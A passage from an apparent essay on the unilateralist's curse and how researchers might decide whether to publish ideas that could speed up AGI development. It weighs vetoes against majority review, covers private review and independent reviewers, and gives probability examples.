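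Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, objected to conforming at all, arguing that many people who improved the world did so against the wishes of most of those around them. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that their principle might not have improved history, and discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his peers presumably thought it wrong. Hornbein added that people already have many reasons not to stand out, including loyalty to friends and fear of losing their funding. He wanted those who argue for silence to name a specific harm instead of appealing to the curse.

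That is a reasonable demand, and estimating the expected speed-up is one way to meet it. But Hornbein's general case is weaker for AGI than for most innovations. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains why with a medical example. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model predicts side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Society often has protections like these, so one person's optimism does little damage. Armstrong thought future AI lacked them because it was a new and poorly regulated technology with a small chance of disaster. Laboratories do test ideas they take from posts, but mostly to find out whether they improve performance.

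Giving everyone a veto would make harmful posts less likely to be published, but good posts more likely to be blocked. If ten people have to approve a good post, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and their examples include the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Conjecture's rule that every project member must agree has this weakness. With six members and the same 5% chance of error, a harmless project would stay private about 26% of the time, even before any outsiders saw it.

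A majority vote makes both mistakes less likely. If three reviewers each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3\times 0.05^2\times 0.95+0.05^3\approx 0.7\%$$

When weighing a disclosure, the independence of reviewers matters more than their number. Three friends who learned about AI from the same blog may give little more protection than one. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* pointed out that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from forecasters who don't usually agree. The commenter advised forming opinions alone but combining several people's judgments before an important action.

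### Private review before posting

A form of private review is customary in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it before publishing the flaw, so that the company has time to fix it. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate mostly about biological risks, one participant concluded from this practice that people should first take dangerous information to those best able to reduce the danger.

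With AGI, it is less clear who those people are. A software company wants to remove a flaw from its product, but an AI laboratory that learns of a better way to build AGI would probably want to use it. Even the laboratory's safety team may have to tell colleagues who work on capabilities. An alignment researcher with no product to improve is a safer reviewer, though perhaps a worse judge of whether the idea would work.

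For a high-level idea, three reviewers are probably enough. They should include someone who tends to favour openness and someone who tends to favour caution, and each should write down an estimate before hearing the others' views. Reviewers can disagree about only one input, which makes it easier to identify the source of the dispute. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the idea secret, there is a 14% chance that at least one will reveal it, so an author with a very dangerous idea might ask only one person.

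The reviewers can recommend publishing only part of a draft. An author might publish a timeline without the path to AGI it assumes, or describe an alignment problem without the settings that make the system work. If two of three reviewers object to a paragraph, the author can often remove it and keep the argument.

Waiting for a review usually does much less harm than a serious mistake, because the author can still publish later but can't take a post back. However, waiting can do lasting harm. In the same forum debate, someone pointed out that if the designers of the programming language C had learned early enough how attackers would exploit it, they might have made it safer before so much software depended on it. Alignment researchers could similarly lose the chance to influence a design once companies have built products around it. An author should therefore give reviewers a deadline and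 decide beforehand what to do if nobody replies.
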